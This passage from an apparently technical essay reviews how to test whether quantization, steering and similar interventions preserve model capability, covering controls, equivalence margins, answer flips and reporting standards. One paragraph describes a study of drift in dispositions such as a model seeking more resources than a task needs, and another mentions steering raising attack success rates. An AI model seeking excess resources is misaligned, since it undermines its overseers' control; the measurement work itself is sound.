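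*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes both checks in a study of ways to reduce the cost of running models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 220 prompts covering English and Chinese prose, arithmetic, programming and harder problems, and another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7. The unmodified model answered each prompt twice, and each optimized version answered it once. Kaplan then subtracted the average of the unmodified model's two ratings from the optimized version's rating.

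Two controls had a true difference of zero:

- The two sets of answers from the unmodified model should receive equal ratings on average. They differed by −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.
- In speculative decoding, a cheaper model drafts tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict rule, the output has the same probabilities as the full model's own output, apart from rounding. A difference would therefore point to a fault in the software, and this control exposed two such faults during development.

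As positive controls, Kaplan used two versions of the model that skip its later layers. In earlier measurements, they had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points. The new test detected both losses in the right order, but measured them at 1.07 and 1.67 points, partly because the new prompts included harder problems. The test could clearly detect damage, but the measured size of a loss differed between sets of prompts.

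Kaplan set the equivalence margin at 0.3 rating points before the run. A 4-bit version of Qwen was well within that margin, with a difference of +0.01 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.12). A 3-bit version lost 0.70 points overall, with losses of 1.11 on hard problems and 0.09 on arithmetic. The arithmetic ratings could hardly have shown a gradual decline, because the original model had top marks on every arithmetic prompt and the 3-bit version still got nearly all of them right.

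Even this careful study overstates one result in its abstract, which describes the 4-bit version as indistinguishable from the original on Chinese prose at a resolution of 0.3 points. The 95% interval ran from −0.42 to +0.10, which is too wide to pass the test at that resolution, and Kaplan's own table lists the result as undetermined. The 4-bit model may well be just as good at Chinese, but 40 prompts were too few to show it.

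The same controls would suit separation training. Adding an adapter whose weights are all zero should leave every score unchanged, apart from small numerical differences. A copy trained on the same texts without the term that pushes concepts apart would help distinguish the effect of separation from that of fine-tuning. The positive control could be the public RepBend version of Llama 3 8B, which lost 26 GSM8K points in the tests by Simko and colleagues. If new tests showed no loss for that model, they would need to be changed before anyone relied on them.

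In October 2026, Kaplan adapted the method to measure drift in a model's dispositions, such as whether it seeks more resources than a task needs. The study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice containing a known share of harmful answers, then compared each version with a copy trained only on correct advice. The null test on self-interest compared two sets of answers from the same version. The sets differed significantly for 2 of 40 versions, which is what chance would produce. Unlike the margin in the earlier study, the reference bounds (5 percentage points, or 0.3 on the rating scale) were not fixed before the measurements.

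The study also shows that a conclusion can depend heavily on test conditions. When three quarters of the training advice was harmful and the model reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest changed by −1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4), well within 5 points. With reasoning switched off, the same model's rate fell by 30.4 points. These results measure dispositions, not mathematical skills, but a capability could also be preserved in one mode and lost in the other, as may have happened with RepBend on GSM8K.

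### The same score from different answers

Dutta and colleagues showed in 2024 that compressing a model can switch many of its answers between right and wrong while barely changing its accuracy. Singh found the same pattern across a much larger set of published results. Accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those the compressed model got a different set of questions right. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question MMLU subject, the model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

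Some flips are only noise. In Kaplan's September study, the original Qwen model solved 19 of 27 hard mathematics problems on one attempt and 15 on the next.

Flips can also hide a loss in one subject behind gains in others, and the loss is hard to detect unless researchers already suspect that subject. Suppose a model loses 20 correct answers and gains 5 in an MMLU subject with 100 questions, a fall of 15 points. The p-value for that subject alone is about 0.004. If researchers tested all 57 subjects and multiplied the p-value by 57 to correct for the number of tests, it would rise to 0.23, far from significant. They have a much better chance of detecting the loss if they name in advance the subjects most at risk, such as virology and computer security.

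Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip between right and wrong. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the 12,032 questions never flipped. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. Dropping questions is riskier for separation training because, if a damaged model produces gibberish, it may fail questions that the original always answered correctly, which this method removes.

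Changes in token probabilities can help predict how often a model will choose a different token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured this in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed versions of models from nine families. It used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the probabilities of three tokens go from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the total variation is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/2, or 0.10. The share of token choices that changed was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 0.10 would mean roughly one changed choice in ten.

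The KL value in that example is only about 0.027, so a small KL penalty can still allow many changed tokens. But the rule may not hold for separation training, because it pushes a model in a chosen direction instead of adding something close to random noise.

Counting changed tokens also can't replace testing whether the final answers are still correct, because some changes matter much more than others. Kaplan replaced single tokens in Qwen's answers with plausible alternatives. Replacing a digit changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a punctuation mark, although the model had been almost equally confident about both.

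### Abilities outside the benchmarks

Even if a model passed a question-by-question check on GSM8K, MMLU and AGIEval, it could have changed in ways that none of them measures. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues looked for such changes across 67 behaviours, including conciseness, initiative, thoroughness and refusal.

The researchers used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 67 behaviours, they computed a concept direction from the difference in means and found the range of steering strengths that didn't make the text break down. They then steered the model at five strengths within that range on up to 96 prompts, from coding tasks to borderline harmful requests. With four answers per prompt at each strength, this came to about 128,000 answers per model. A separate language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67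 behaviours, and the researchers measured how each score changed as steering grew stronger. Between 47 and 52 directions per model reliably changed their own target behaviour, and the researchers counted only these as sources of side effects.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The effects therefore depended on the directions chosen and weren't created by the scoring process alone.

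A single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variance in the side effects. But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed that pattern. They also treated non-significant effects as zero, although their design could miss effects smaller than about 0.10 to 0.12 points, so some of the pairs they counted as unaffected may have had small side effects.

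Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast the side effects using only the unsteered model. They estimated how steering at one layer would affect a later layer, then used linear probes there to predict which behaviours would change. Among the tenth of side effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. They were less successful at predicting size, and knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering was a better guide to the largest effects.

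Comparing steering directions was a poor way to predict their side effects. The cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several related measures explained 23%. Part of the reason is that side effects are often asymmetric, which cosine cannot capture. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A small cosine between the harmfulness direction and an arithmetic direction would therefore be weak evidence that separation training is safe for arithmetic.

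The study did not test GSM8K or MMLU, and its scores depend on language-model judges. Two judges agreed closely, but blind human ratings gave the same ordering as the main judge on only four of fifteen headline behaviours. The results are more useful as a warning about how many behaviours one intervention can affect than as a precise measurement of each change.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three models, aiming to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measured the side effects on 17 datasets covering both reasoning and behaviour. It combined the changes by taking the square root of their mean square, so gains could not cancel losses. In the three-benchmark example, this gives √((2.0² + 0.3² + 0.5²)/3), or 1.2 points, compared with a mean gap of −0.4. However, chance changes cannot cancel either, so with the standard errors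 in the example, the measure would come to about 0.5 points even if there were no real change.

Siu and colleagues found that the average side effects of steering on reasoning stayed below 2% in all cases, while some social behaviours, such as flattering the user, changed much more. They tested reasoning with GPQA and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), so the result doesn't directly apply to MMLU or GSM8K. They normally rejected steering directions that changed the model's output probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without that check, side effects increased in most cases and often more than doubled. This gives some support for using KL penalties in separation training, although the experiment tested how to choose steering directions, not how to change weights.

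*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that steering toward traits with no obvious link to refusal shifted attack success rates by up to 57 points, even though most of its MMLU results barely changed. Summary scores can also hide a failure to change the intended behaviour. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering against stereotypes reduced stereotyped answers in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers.

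### What a finite test can support

A developer could rightly object that there is always another test to demand, since no finite set of tests can prove that all of a model's abilities survived. This is true of every kind of fine-tuning. Suppose researchers drew 50 skills at random from everything a model can do and found that none had declined. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of all its skills could still have declined. Real benchmarks are not chosen at random, so their results don't support even that limit.

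A claim that capability was preserved should name the tasks, the margin and the conditions, as in "With the standard chat template and written working, the loss on GSM8K-style problems is below 2 points." Others can check that claim, whereas no benchmark can support one as broad as "The method preserves general capability." The conditions include details such as the scoring rule. In one of Singh's tests, changing only how the software extracted answers from the same generated text raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

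Singh proposes that authors state a margin, run a paired equivalence test, report how many answers changed, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the results for each question. The extra analysis is cheap. The *evalci* software by Chandrahas, for instance, reads question-level results from common evaluation programs and calculates an interval for the paired difference. For separation training, a useful report would:

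- fix a margin for each benchmark before testing, and give the reason for it
- report the accuracy gap and its 90% interval for every benchmark, not just the average
- count the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and release the question-level results
- give the number of questions, the prompt, the chat template, the scoring rule and the sampling and reasoning settings
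- include a rerun of the original model, a copy trained without the separation term, and a model with known damage
- repeat the training with several seeds, and keep the final test questions out of the choice of settings
- test long written answers, other languages and harmless requests that sound dangerous
- limit the claim to the tasks and conditions that passed, and call the rest inconclusive or worse, as the intervals show
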